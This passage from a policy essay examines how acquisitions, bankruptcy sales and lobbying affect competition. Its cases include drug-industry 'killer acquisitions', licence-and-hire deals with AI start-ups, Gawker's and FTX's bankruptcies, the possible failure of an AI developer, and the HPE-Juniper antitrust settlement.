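The best-known evidence comes from the pharmaceutical industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed about 16,000 drug projects to see what happened after a larger company bought the developer. A company that already sells a drug gains less from a new one that would reduce its existing sales, so it has a reason to drop the project.

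They counted a project as overlapping if it treated the same kind of disease as one of the buyer's drugs and worked by the same biological mechanism. They then compared overlapping projects with other acquired projects, which helps separate the effect of wanting to remove a competitor from the disruption that follows any takeover. In a given year, development continued on about 17.5 percent of the non-overlapping projects but only 13.4 percent of the overlapping ones, so overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue. The gap was larger where the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years left.

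"Killer Acquisitions" assumes that some buyers of overlapping projects always shut them down and that the rest behaved like other buyers. On that assumption, about 23 percent of overlapping purchases would have to be killer acquisitions to explain the gap in shutdown rates. Slightly under a quarter of all purchases overlapped, so the estimate is 5.3 percent of the total. A different assumption about how the rest behaved raises it to 7.4 percent. Overlapping purchases were also unusually common just below the value at which companies had to notify the authorities.

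That last finding applies best to AI, because it suggests that companies with something to hide from a merger review arrange their purchases to avoid one. The rest applies less well. A drug project can disappear when its owner stops the trials, and patents may stop others from resuming it. But AI engineers take their knowledge with them to a new employer, and most of these buyers wanted to use it. Suleyman's team kept working on consumer AI at Microsoft, and Nvidia turned Groq's designs into a product.

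Meador has suggested a version of the theory that fits AI better. In a speech quoted by WilmerHale, Meador cited a December 2025 report for the claim that companies may hire talented people to keep them from competitors rather than to use their skills productively. Meador called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". Nobody has yet measured how often this happens in AI with data comparable to the drug study's. A deal can also weaken competition when the buyer develops and sells the start-up's technology, because customers get the product but have one fewer independent supplier.

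### The case for allowing these deals

Investors fund start-ups partly because they expect to sell them. Training AI models costs so much that many start-ups cannot continue alone, and a licence-and-hire deal can repay investors who might otherwise lose everything. Poolside, for example, plans to distribute its $6 billion to investors by the end of 2027. If regulators blocked these deals, fewer people might fund new challengers to Microsoft or Nvidia.

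This is a good argument for letting start-ups be sold, but a weaker one for letting the buyers avoid review. Defenders reply that review is slow and uncertain. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC to reportedly closely review big tech talent deals from startups* reports that Ferguson has blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for driving companies to the workaround. Adobe spent 15 months trying to buy the design company Figma before giving up in December 2023 because regulators objected. An AI start-up running out of money might not last that long. But Figma went public in 2025 at a valuation close to Adobe's $20 billion offer, so a failed sale does not always ruin a company or its investors.

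Employees also benefit from being free to change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, which has helped engineers found new companies as well as join existing ones. A rule that prevented Microsoft from hiring an Inflection engineer would harm the engineer. But Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders not to sue, and lent some of the staff back, neither of which is part of ordinary recruitment. A duty to notify could apply to such payments without restricting anyone who wanted a new job.

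Finally, these deals have not left AI models in the hands of one company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers still compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, and none of the start-ups in the table was leading that race. The argument is less persuasive for chips, where Nvidia was already far ahead when it made the Groq deal. It also overlooks the combined effect of several deals, since one company could absorb several promising competitors without any single deal seeming important. The 2023 guidelines allow US authorities to examine a series of acquisitions as a whole, and Nvidia has now made three licence-and-hire deals in a year. Mandatory notification of large deals of this kind would let the authorities consider that pattern before staff move under the next one.

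## Gawker and FTX: how bankruptcy moves a critic or an AI stake to new owners

A start-up that runs out of money before it finds a buyer may end up in bankruptcy court, where its assets usually go to the highest bidder. Bankruptcy can also break up a publisher that has lost a lawsuit, or force the sale of a failed investor's shares in an AI company. Gawker Media, whose websites had written about the billionaire Peter Thiel, went bankrupt in 2016 because it lost a privacy suit that he had secretly financed. In 2024 the managers of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, sold its shares in the AI developer Anthropic to repay customers.

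### How a bankruptcy sale works

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company that cannot pay its debts keep operating. Its creditors must stop trying to collect during the case. The company can ask the court to approve a plan that reduces or postpones what it owes. It can also sell some or all of its assets and divide the money among the creditors.

Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, according to the law firm White & Case (2020), a company making such a sale must notify those affected, give them a chance to be heard, and get the court's approval. The buyer then takes the assets free of liens and most liabilities, so someone who buys a bankrupt publisher's websites does not have to take on the court judgment that ruined it.

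Large bankruptcy sales still go through merger control, but the waiting period is normally 15 days instead of 30, because a failing company may run out of cash during a long review. The authorities can extend the wait, and the court cannot approve the sale until it ends. After that, an opponent has little time to stop the sale. According to an article on Mondaq, if the court finds that the buyer acted in good faith, a successful appeal does not undo the purchase unless a judge had put the sale on hold.

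The National Law Review points out that antitrust law still applies in bankruptcy, even to sales that nobody had to report. In 2023 the energy drink company Monster bought its bankrupt rival Bang for $362 million. Bloomberg Law's *Battling the Antitrust Monster in Chapter 11* (2023) uses the case to show how severely an antitrust review can complicate a bankruptcy.

### The failing-firm defence

Companies can defend a merger that would otherwise be unlawful by showing that the business for sale was about to fail. If that business closed, its customers would lose an alternative supplier, and the intended buyer's market power would grow even without the merger, as The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights* explains. The Supreme Court first accepted this argument in 1930, in a case about International Shoe, according to Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*.

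The U.S. Department of Justice sets out the conditions in the 2023 Merger Guidelines. The companies must show all of the following:

- The business will probably fail, which usually means that it could not meet its financial obligations in the near future. Falling sales or losses alone are not enough.
- It has little or no prospect of reorganising under Chapter 11.
- The proposed buyer is the only one available. The failing company must have made a genuine effort to find reasonable offers from buyers who would do less harm to competition.

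Under the last condition, Bloomberg Law notes, a failing company must be willing to accept less than market value, down to what its assets would fetch in a liquidation. Suppose a dominant company offers $10 billion for a failing rival whose assets would fetch $2 billion in a liquidation. If a newcomer offers $3 billion and would keep the business going, the rival cannot use the defence to accept the $10 billion offer.

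The rival's creditors would lose $7 billion, so they have a strong reason to argue that the newcomer's offer is not serious. A dominant company can often outbid others because it gains from removing a competitor as well as from the assets. A bankruptcy court seeking the highest price will therefore tend to favour the bidder that antitrust authorities most want to block.

### Thiel's lawsuit and the end of Gawker

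In 2007 a Gawker site published an article saying that Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, was gay. Five years later Gawker posted an excerpt from a video of the wrestler Hulk Hogan having sex. Hogan, whose real name was Terry Bollea, sued for invasion of privacy (Barajas and Segal, 2016, *What does the billionaire-funded Gawker suit mean for media?*). In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded him $140 million, of which $115 million was compensation and $25 million was punitive damages.

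That May, after *Forbes* revealed his role, Thiel admitted spending about $10 million on the case. *Billionaire admits he secretly funded Gawker's downfall* (Tacopino, 2016) reports that he had also paid lawyers to look for other people with claims against Gawker, intending to cripple it financially. Thiel described his motive as "specific deterrence" rather than revenge.

The award was nearly three times Gawker's annual revenue. Gawker could not pay it or post the bond needed to delay collection during an appeal, so it filed for Chapter 11 in June. In August the broadcaster Univision won the auction for most of Gawker's assets with a $135 million bid. Univision kept sister sites such as Gizmodo and Jezebel but not Gawker.com, which stopped publishing.

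In November Gawker settled with Hogan for a reported $31 million. It also agreed to take down the stories behind three Thiel-funded lawsuits, according to Fortune (2016). Some analysts had given Gawker a good chance of overturning the verdict or greatly reducing it on appeal. But in a statement reprinted by Above the Law (2016), Gawker's founder, Nick Denton, said Thiel had promised to back Hogan until "his final victory", at a cost of less than 1 percent of Thiel's wealth. Gawker dropped the appeal, so no higher court ruled on the verdict that had destroyed the company.

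Gawker.com and its archive stayed with the bankrupt estate. Thiel bid for them in January 2018, and press-freedom advocates began saving copies of the articles because they worried he would delete them. That April, Thiel agreed to drop his bid, and the estate's administrator agreed to end an investigation into possible legal claims against him. The media owner Bryan Goldberg bought the site in July for $1.35 million. Anyone who wanted to erase more than a decade of reporting could have outbid Goldberg for far less than the lawsuit had cost.

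Thiel's defenders have a good case. Hogan had a real grievance, a jury agreed with him, and a sex tape posted without consent is a poor example of journalism that holds the powerful to account. American law generally lets outsiders pay for lawsuits, and civil rights groups have long done so. Without Thiel's money, Hogan might not have been able to take a media company to trial. Before the auction, Thiel wrote in an opinion piece that he was happy to have played a part in Gawker's failure and would do it again, as Fortune (2016) reported.

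However, a funder who wants to destroy the defendant may run a case differently from a plaintiff who wants compensation. Press reports at the time said Hogan's lawyers had dropped a claim that Gawker's insurer might have had to cover, which made the company less able to pay. Gawker also did not know who was financing Hogan's case when it had to decide whether to settle before trial. A rule requiring plaintiffs to disclose their funders would have given Gawker that information without preventing Hogan from suing. The case is a weaker precedent against careful publishers, because few of them would have posted the video.

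### SLAPPs and the verdict against Greenpeace

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit brought mainly to burden a critic with legal costs, whether or not the plaintiff expects to win. A large company can spend several million dollars on lawyers with little effect on its finances, while a small nonprofit may have to retract a report or close before the case reaches trial. Other critics see this and keep quiet.

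Most American states have anti-SLAPP laws, which typically let a defendant ask for early dismissal and pause the expensive exchange of documents and testimony while the judge decides. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has enough support to succeed. Otherwise, the judge dismisses the case and usually orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. The United States has no federal anti-SLAPP law, and a company can sometimes choose to sue in a state without one. The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that offers similar protection in cross-border cases.

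North Dakota had no anti-SLAPP law when Energy Transfer, the developer of the Dakota Access oil pipeline, sued Greenpeace there over the 2016 and 2017 protests. A federal judge had already dismissed an earlier version of the suit. In March 2025 a state jury found Greenpeace liable for defamation and other wrongs and awarded about $667 million. The trial judge later reduced the sum to $345 million. On November 2, 2026, he denied a new trial, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace (2026) calls the trial "error-filled" and is appealing.

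People disagree about whether this was a SLAPP. Energy Transfer says it sued over unlawful conduct, not speech, and it persuaded a jury. *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace's rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a committee of lawyers and scholars who watched all 18 days of the trial blamed judicial bias and a tainted jury for the verdict. But the committee is not a neutral observer, since its members include Steven Donziger, who spent years suing the oil company Chevron. The trial judge's decision to cut the award by almost half is better evidence that the jury awarded too much.

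Greenpeace's international arm, which is based in the Netherlands, has sued Energy Transfer there under the new European protections. The case was moving forward in June 2026, according to *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026). Greenpeace could win compensation, but a Dutch court cannot cancel a North Dakota judgment.

An early-dismissal law would have helped Greenpeace most if the case against it was as weak as it says. The law would have done little for Gawker, because Hogan's claim was strong enough to reach a jury. Even a modest judgment could close nonprofits that monitor AI companies, since they are usually much smaller than Greenpeace and may not be insured. One critic of OpenAI has had trouble getting any insurance.

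### FTX's shares in Anthropic

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic in late 2021 for a 13.5 percent stake, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). FTX failed in November 2022 with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Anthropic issued new shares to other investors, which reduced FTX's stake to about 7.8 percent by early 2024.

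In February 2024 a bankruptcy judge in Delaware approved the sale, after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected, as the American Bankruptcy Institute reports. FTX could then wait for a good moment to sell. It found buyers in two rounds:

- In March 2024 it agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. An Abu Dhabi state investment company took 16.6 million of them for $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street took 3.3 million for $100 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Funds managed by Fidelity also bought some.
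- It later sold the remaining 15 million for $452 million. The largest buyer was the venture capital firm G Squared, with 4.5 million, according to Patrick, in *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabian money, citing national security, according to Newsio's (2024) copy of a CNBC story. Its founders had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. The US government could also have intervened, since a federal committee reviews foreign investments that may threaten national security. Even so, a different Gulf state ended up with more than a third of FTX's Anthropic shares.

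Together the sales raised $1.336 billion, about 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The buyers did much better. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17. That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

FTX's 7.8 percent stake would be a smaller share of Anthropic today, because the company has issued many more shares since 2024. Just before the offering, Grigera Naón valued the old stake at about $35 billion, when the proposed price put Anthropic's value at up to $1.4 trillion. That implies a stake of about 2.5 percent. At the first-day closing price, 2.5 percent would be worth about $44 billion, roughly 33 times what the estate received and 87 times what FTX paid. At the offering price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, it would be worth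 about $37 billion.

Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling. But they were managing money owed to customers, who had already waited more than a year, and nobody could have relied on the price rising so far.

None of this gave anyone control of Anthropic, because the shares carried no votes. Even with votes, a 7.8 percent holding divided among dozens of buyers could not have directed the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes further limits the company has since put on its shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share, regardless of how much stock they or anyone else owns.

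Some of Anthropic's business partners now hold non-voting shares that generally become voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. If one of these partners went bankrupt, the sale of its shares could therefore give the new owner votes, but the founders' special share would still outvote that owner. These protections would help much less if Anthropic itself became insolvent, because its creditors and a judge would then have a say in what happened to its models.

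### Could a leading AI company fail?

OpenAI is growing quickly but running large losses. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 a quarter earlier.

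The $10.9 billion operating loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. But an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, and share-based pay uses no cash. OpenAI can keep going as long as investors and lenders are willing to cover its cash shortfall. They have become somewhat more cautious, since OpenAI has lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

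Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it had $131 billion on hand before it went public and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It also recorded a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to an accounting rule that made Anthropic revalue certain notes as its share price rose.

Anthropic's greater risk is its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, that equals almost 12 years of sales. The commitments are not loans, and Anthropic will pay them over many years, but they could become as much of a burden as debt if demand fell short. Neither company looks close to bankruptcy. That could change if investors lost confidence in AI generally, because a developer would then need new money just as it became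 hardest to raise.

### Who would buy a failed developer?

A company that bought OpenAI out of bankruptcy would have to pay for its operations as well as its assets. The operating loss alone is almost $44 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. A buyer could cut research and staff, but would still need a lot of money and computing power to keep serving OpenAI's customers. The obvious candidates are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, along with a few state investment funds. The five companies already compete with OpenAI, sell to it, or do both.

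Suppliers and lenders would have an advantage as bidders. A lender with a claim on particular assets can usually bid for them with the debt it is owed instead of cash. Chapter 11 lets a bankrupt company cancel unfinished contracts, including commitments to rent chips. A supplier whose contract is cancelled has to seek compensation alongside the other creditors, and may prefer to take over the business.

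The court could sell the models, the code and any chips the company owned, but not the staff. Competitors could hire the best engineers before the auction without the court's approval, much as Microsoft hired Inflection's. The winning bidder might then own a model it could run but not improve, which would lose value within months. A developer in trouble might well choose a licence-and-hire deal over bankruptcy for that reason, and the public would hear of it only after the staff had moved.

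No special US law covers the failure of an AI developer. When a bank fails, a federal agency takes it over, protects insured depositors and arranges a sale, often within a weekend. An AI company would go through ordinary bankruptcy, where a judge reviewing a sale would mainly ask whether it was honest and brought a good price. If the sale would break the company's privacy promises, the court must appoint an ombudsman to advise on customers' personal data, such as their conversations with a chatbot. No similar rule requires the court to consider whether a buyer could be trusted with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

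Competition authorities would still review the sale, and a rival bidder would struggle to use the failing-firm defence. OpenAI's losses alone would not be enough. A company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue could probably reorganise by cancelling contracts and spending less on new models, and several investors might want the smaller business. Selling copies of the models to more than one buyer might also preserve some competition, though each would probably pay less for a copy than for exclusive rights.

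The government could unintentionally make the defence easier to use. If officials excluded foreign bidders for security reasons, as Anthropic excluded the Saudis, only a few American companies might be able to afford the purchase. If enough of the others were unwilling to bid, a dominant AI provider could credibly claim to be the only available buyer.

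## Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper: antitrust lawyers overruled and dismissed

When government lawyers oppose a company's purchase of a competitor, the company can appeal to their superiors instead of persuading them that the deal is lawful or beating them in court. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and networking equipment, did this in 2025, after lawyers in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division would not accept its terms for buying Juniper Networks. Their superiors settled the case less than two weeks before the trial, and the department then fired two officials who had objected.

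The details are public because a group of states obtained emails and sworn testimony from those involved. Judge P. Casey Pitts described what the states found in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), which approved the settlement on August 12, 2026.

### The merger and the lawsuit

HPE agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper for $14 billion. Both companies sold wireless networks to large organisations. HPE was the second-largest supplier in the United States and Juniper the third. Together with Cisco, the largest, they had more than 70 percent of the market.

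Juniper was the smallest of the three but growing fast. In 2019 it bought a start-up called Mist Systems, whose software uses machine learning to find faults in a network. Juniper's North American market share rose from 1.7 percent that year to 10.7 percent in 2024. HPE ran an internal training programme called "Beat Mist", and its chief executive told the head of its wireless business that Mist was "your biggest threat". At the end of January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop the merger, arguing that it would raise prices and reduce innovation.

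The government's expert estimated that the combined company would have 26.7 percent of the market, and HPE's expert estimated 27.1 percent. By either estimate, the merger raised the concentration index by more than 300 points and left it above 3,300, well past the thresholds in the 2023 guidelines. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and both estimates were below the 30 percent share at which courts generally presume a merger unlawful under a 1963 Supreme Court decision.

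### How HPE went over the staff's heads

HPE hired three people to lobby the new administration. William Levi had been chief of staff to the attorney general in President Trump's first term, and after the 2024 election he recommended candidates for senior Justice Department posts. He testified that his lists had probably included several of the officials who later handled the HPE case. Mike Davis was an old friend of Gail Slater, who became head of the Antitrust Division. When the department sued, Davis had applauded online, writing that a merger of "3 into 2" had to be challenged. Arthur Schwartz, who reportedly had ties to the vice president and the director of the CIA, worked on the national security argument for the merger.

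Around April 15, 2025, Davis met Slater and one of her deputies, Omeed Assefi. They discussed a settlement in which HPE would license Mist's software to a competitor and promise to invest in the United States. Levi then sent Assefi a draft offering more than $70 billion of American investment over five years, a larger factory in Wisconsin and $50 million for engineering courses. On April 30, Levi, Davis and two people from HPE, including its chief operating and legal officer, John Schultz, met Assefi at a private club in Washington. Schultz left believing that Assefi had agreed to settle.

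Other officials in the division had disagreed, reasoning that if HPE only licensed the software, the merged company would keep all of both companies' customers and the market would be just as concentrated. They wanted a divestiture, the forced sale of part of a business, and on May 16 they asked HPE to sell Mist along with the Juniper business line that included wireless networks. HPE had already written that it would not sell either company's wireless business, and it argued that the operations were too entangled to separate.

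Slater also objected to the investment promises, which had nothing to do with wireless networks. William Rinner, the deputy who oversaw mergers, said in a speech on June 4, "We do not plan to hash out merger settlements over martinis." The same day, HPE also offered to sell Instant On, a line of wireless equipment marketed mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. Slater, Rinner and Roger Alford, her principal deputy, met the company the next day and rejected the offer. Alford testified that he ended the meeting by shaking each person's hand and telling them there should be no more lobbyists. HPE describes a friendlier meeting, at which officials called the offer an improvement.

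HPE then appealed to the department's leadership. It says it was frustrated because the division had seemed ready to accept a licence and then changed its mind, and because it thought the division was not taking national security seriously. On June 18 Levi and Schultz met Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, who passed the negotiations to Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general. The division's staff apparently took no part in the talks after June 10. They were still preparing for trial around June 25, when HPE's trial lawyer told them the case had settled. The department says Woodward did discuss the matter with the division during those two weeks.

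HPE and the department agreed on the final terms within a day. At 4:54 a.m. on June 27, HPE sent the department a draft that included the licence, the sale of Instant On, the investment plan and a promise not to raise prices for a year except to match inflation. That evening Schultz emailed Woodward a draft of the competitive impact statement, in which the government explains to the public how a settlement will affect competition. Schultz acknowledged that the department normally writes this document itself. Rinner testified that the department made no significant changes to HPE's draft apart from removing the price promise. The two sides filed the settlement that night without the price promise or the investment plan.

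### The alleged threat and the dismissals

Alford testified that during a heated phone call about the settlement, Davis told Slater, "If you don't approve this settlement, I will destroy you," and said he would destroy her job at the department. Alford was repeating what Slater had told him. Pitts noted that neither the department nor HPE meaningfully contested the states' overall account of the negotiations, but he did not rule on whether Davis had made the threat.

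In July 2025 the department put Alford and Rinner on leave and then fired them, citing "insubordination". Alford testified that he later heard they were fired as punishment for objecting to the settlement. He also testified that, according to Slater, Davis had taken credit for the firings.

That August, in a speech at a technology policy conference, *The Rule of Law Versus the Rule of Lobbyists*, Alford (2025) accused Mizelle and Woodward of having "perverted justice". The department called his remarks "the delusional musings of a disgruntled ex", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ ‘Perverted Justice’ in HPE Deal, Dismissed Official Says*. The department said it had settled the case on its merits, including national security concerns that the intelligence agencies had raised directly with its leaders.

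Slater resigned on February 12, 2026, days after Mark Hamer, another of her deputies, did. Some newspapers reported that the administration had forced her out. Alford testified that Davis had lobbied Trump and the department's leaders to fire her, and the press reported the same. Pitts did not find that HPE had asked for any of these departures.

Even if HPE had no part in the dismissals, officials considering whether to oppose a well-connected company can see that three who did lost their jobs. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that both federal antitrust agencies have lost experienced people and that those who remain are more cautious.

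### The Tunney Act and what HPE left out

Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must review any consent decree in a government antitrust case, including HPE's. Congress passed the law because of a 1971 settlement in which President Nixon's Justice Department let the conglomerate ITT acquire the Hartford Fire Insurance Company if it sold several smaller subsidiaries. At Senate hearings the next year, the department faced accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention in exchange for the settlement. Senator John Tunney, the law's main sponsor, wanted judges to stop approving such agreements without scrutiny.

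The Act requires the government to publish a proposed settlement, describe the alternatives it considered, and accept public comments for 60 days. The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. The judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

The HPE settlement drew objections from members of Congress and 20 attorneys general. Former Antitrust Division employees told the department that, according to press reports, the deal came from "political back-scratching". The comments improved the terms a little, as the amended version dropped a limit on how many Juniper employees the software's licensee could try to hire. Twelve states and the District of Columbia then joined the case, and Pitts let them question witnesses and demand documents.

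Pitts found that both sides had broken the disclosure rules:

- HPE and Juniper did not report that Schwartz had spoken to Mizelle and Woodward on their behalf, or that Schwartz and Schultz had met senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department. They also left out Schultz's contacts with the National Security Agency and the National Security Council. HPE argued that its conversations with security officials were not about the settlement, but the Act covers any communication "concerning or relevant to" it.
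- The Justice Department claimed that a full trial was the only alternative it had considered. In fact it had also considered much larger divestitures, the investment plan and the price promise.

Pitts held that these failures did not justify rejecting the settlement, because the states had since revealed the missing facts. In Anderson's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval*, an HPE spokesman called the problems procedural and said the company had acted in good faith.

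This reasoning gives companies little incentive to be candid. If a company leaves a lobbyist off its list, the contact stays secret unless somebody notices, and the court may then treat the discovery as having cured the omission.

### Why the judge approved the settlement

Pitts could not reject the settlement solely because of how HPE had obtained it. He had to consider its effect on competition, and he found some benefit in both of its main terms. Instant On had only 0.1 percent of the market in 2024, about a hundredth of Juniper's share. But it already had some large customers, including Domino's Pizza and T-Mobile, and a buyer might use it to break into the market for bigger networks. The company that won the software licence could also take on up to 30 Juniper engineers and 25 sales staff.

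The judge had little doubt that the merger might still reduce competition. He wrote that blocking it would clearly have been better for competition, but he had no power to do that. If he refused the settlement, the department could go to trial, where the companies' combined market share of about 27 percent made its case weaker than those it had won before. HPE could also argue that a larger company would compete better with Cisco, although courts have rejected similar arguments. Or the department could agree with HPE to drop the lawsuit without a judge's permission. If the department lost or gave up, the merger would go ahead with no conditions.

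Pitts put no numbers on this choice, but a simple example shows how it depended on the department's willingness to go to trial. Suppose the settlement would restore a tenth of the competition that the merger removed. Refusing it would then be better on average only if the government had more than a one-in-ten chance of going to trial and winning. A determined department with an average case could easily have a better chance than that. But if the department would rather drop the case than try it, the chance is close to zero, and even a very weak settlement is better than nothing. So the less willing the department is to fight a merger, the easier it is to justify approving whatever settlement it negotiates.

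California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further, saying in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* that the court had approved the deal "under duress" after the administration threatened to dismiss the lawsuit. The judge did not say that, and saw only a reasonable chance that the department would drop the case.

*HPE settlement judge cites limited power to shape US DOJ antitrust settlements* (Kowarski, Eichelberger and May, 2026) notes that a judge can vet a settlement but cannot make the Justice Department keep litigating. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts wonder whether the Act still has any practical force.

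That goes too far, because without the Act's review the public would probably not have learned that the leadership had overruled the division. But the review did not change the outcome much. The states may still bring their own suit against the merger. They would have to undo a good deal of integration, though, because Pitts refused in January 2026 to make HPE and Juniper pause it.

### The case for overruling the staff

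The department's leaders have a better defence than the lobbying story suggests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the division's staff investigated the merger throughout 2024 and may have advised against suing. If so, Woodward's decision to settle was closer to the staff's original advice than the lawsuit was. Trump had also chosen Slater to lead the division, so the dispute was partly among his own appointees.

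Woodward has also defended the principle. In September 2026 he said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. Voters choose a president, who appoints the department's leaders, but they cannot vote out a staff lawyer who brings a bad case. A company that thinks the staff have made a mistake should be able to tell their superiors.

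This is a good argument for letting the leadership make the final decision. It does not justify hiding how the decision came about, because voters cannot hold officials accountable for what is hidden from them, or letting the company write the first draft of the government's public justification.

HPE's other main argument was national security. When the department sued, the companies said in *Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper Networks strongly oppose Department of Justice’s decision* (2025) that the merger would strengthen national security and America's core technology industry. The CIA director and other intelligence officials reportedly backed HPE before the settlement. Slater had told HPE that she did not think creating national champions would make the country safer. The American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, objected that the merger would leave the country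 with fewer suppliers. Outsiders find it hard to settle such disputes because security officials can keep their evidence classified.

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, the evidence of what HPE intended and did is unusually strong. The company wanted to avoid a large divestiture, hired people with access to the officials who could allow that, and got most of what it wanted. The evidence that the settlement went against the public interest is weaker. The merger probably reduced competition, but the government might have lost at trial, and the security benefits may have been real.

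It is also unclear whether the lobbying caused the settlement. According to people who spoke to Sisco and Nylen (2026) for *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals*, Woodward has described merger reviews as largely a tax on dealmaking. He has also rejected at least two other merger challenges, so he might have settled without any lobbying. The department says that Woodward supports merger enforcement, including litigation, when appropriate. If this was capture, it was weakening capture, because the department gave up most of what its own lawyers had sought.

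### Who has run antitrust enforcement since

Assefi, who had met HPE's lobbyists at the private club, became acting head of the Antitrust Division after Slater left. He planned to step down in June 2026, according to *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* (Godoy, 2026). Woodward, who had negotiated the HPE settlement over the division's objections, took direct control of the division late that month. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that he did so without a formal announcement or consultation with the Senate.

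On July 21 Trump nominated Adam Candeub, the general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, as the antitrust division's permanent head, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Nominates FCC Lawyer Adam Candeub to Head Antitrust Division at Justice* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reports that several Democrats challenged his independence at a Senate hearing. Woodward was still giving the division orders in December. CBS News' *DOJ's No. 3 orders antitrust lawyers to assist with immigration detention lawsuits* reports that nearly all the division's lawyers must now help defend the government against suits by detained immigrants, which may leave them less time for mergers.

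Slater has discussed returning to private practice. Hoffman and Goswami (2026) report in *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans a comeback* that she would advise companies trying to get mergers past the administration.

The Justice Department's leaders had cited national security as a reason to settle the HPE case, but it was a reason to sue over another merger, between two defence suppliers. By July 2026 the division's staff had prepared a lawsuit against TransDigm's $960 million purchase of Stellant, according to Sisco and Nylen's sources. The two companies are leading makers of certain radar components for the Navy and Air Force, and Defense Department officials were worried that the merger would leave the military with a single supplier. The Justice Department's leaders had not approved the lawsuit and were negotiating a settlement.

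The Antitrust Division has never been legally independent of the president, who can dismiss its head at any time. The FTC used to have more protection, because Congress had allowed the president to remove its five commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

In March 2025 Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without giving the kind of cause the law required. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could do so, according to WYSU's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent protecting the heads of independent agencies. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control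 it, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. In a narrow ruling on the same day, it held that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before removing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

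*Trump v. Slaughter* came a year after the HPE settlement, but the ruling makes a similar appeal more likely to work at the FTC. A company that cannot persuade the commissioners can now ask the White House to press them, and they know that the president can replace them. Congress would also find it hard to protect a future AI regulator by making it an independent commission, unless the courts gave it the kind of exception they have so far kept for the Federal Reserve.

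### From office networks to AI

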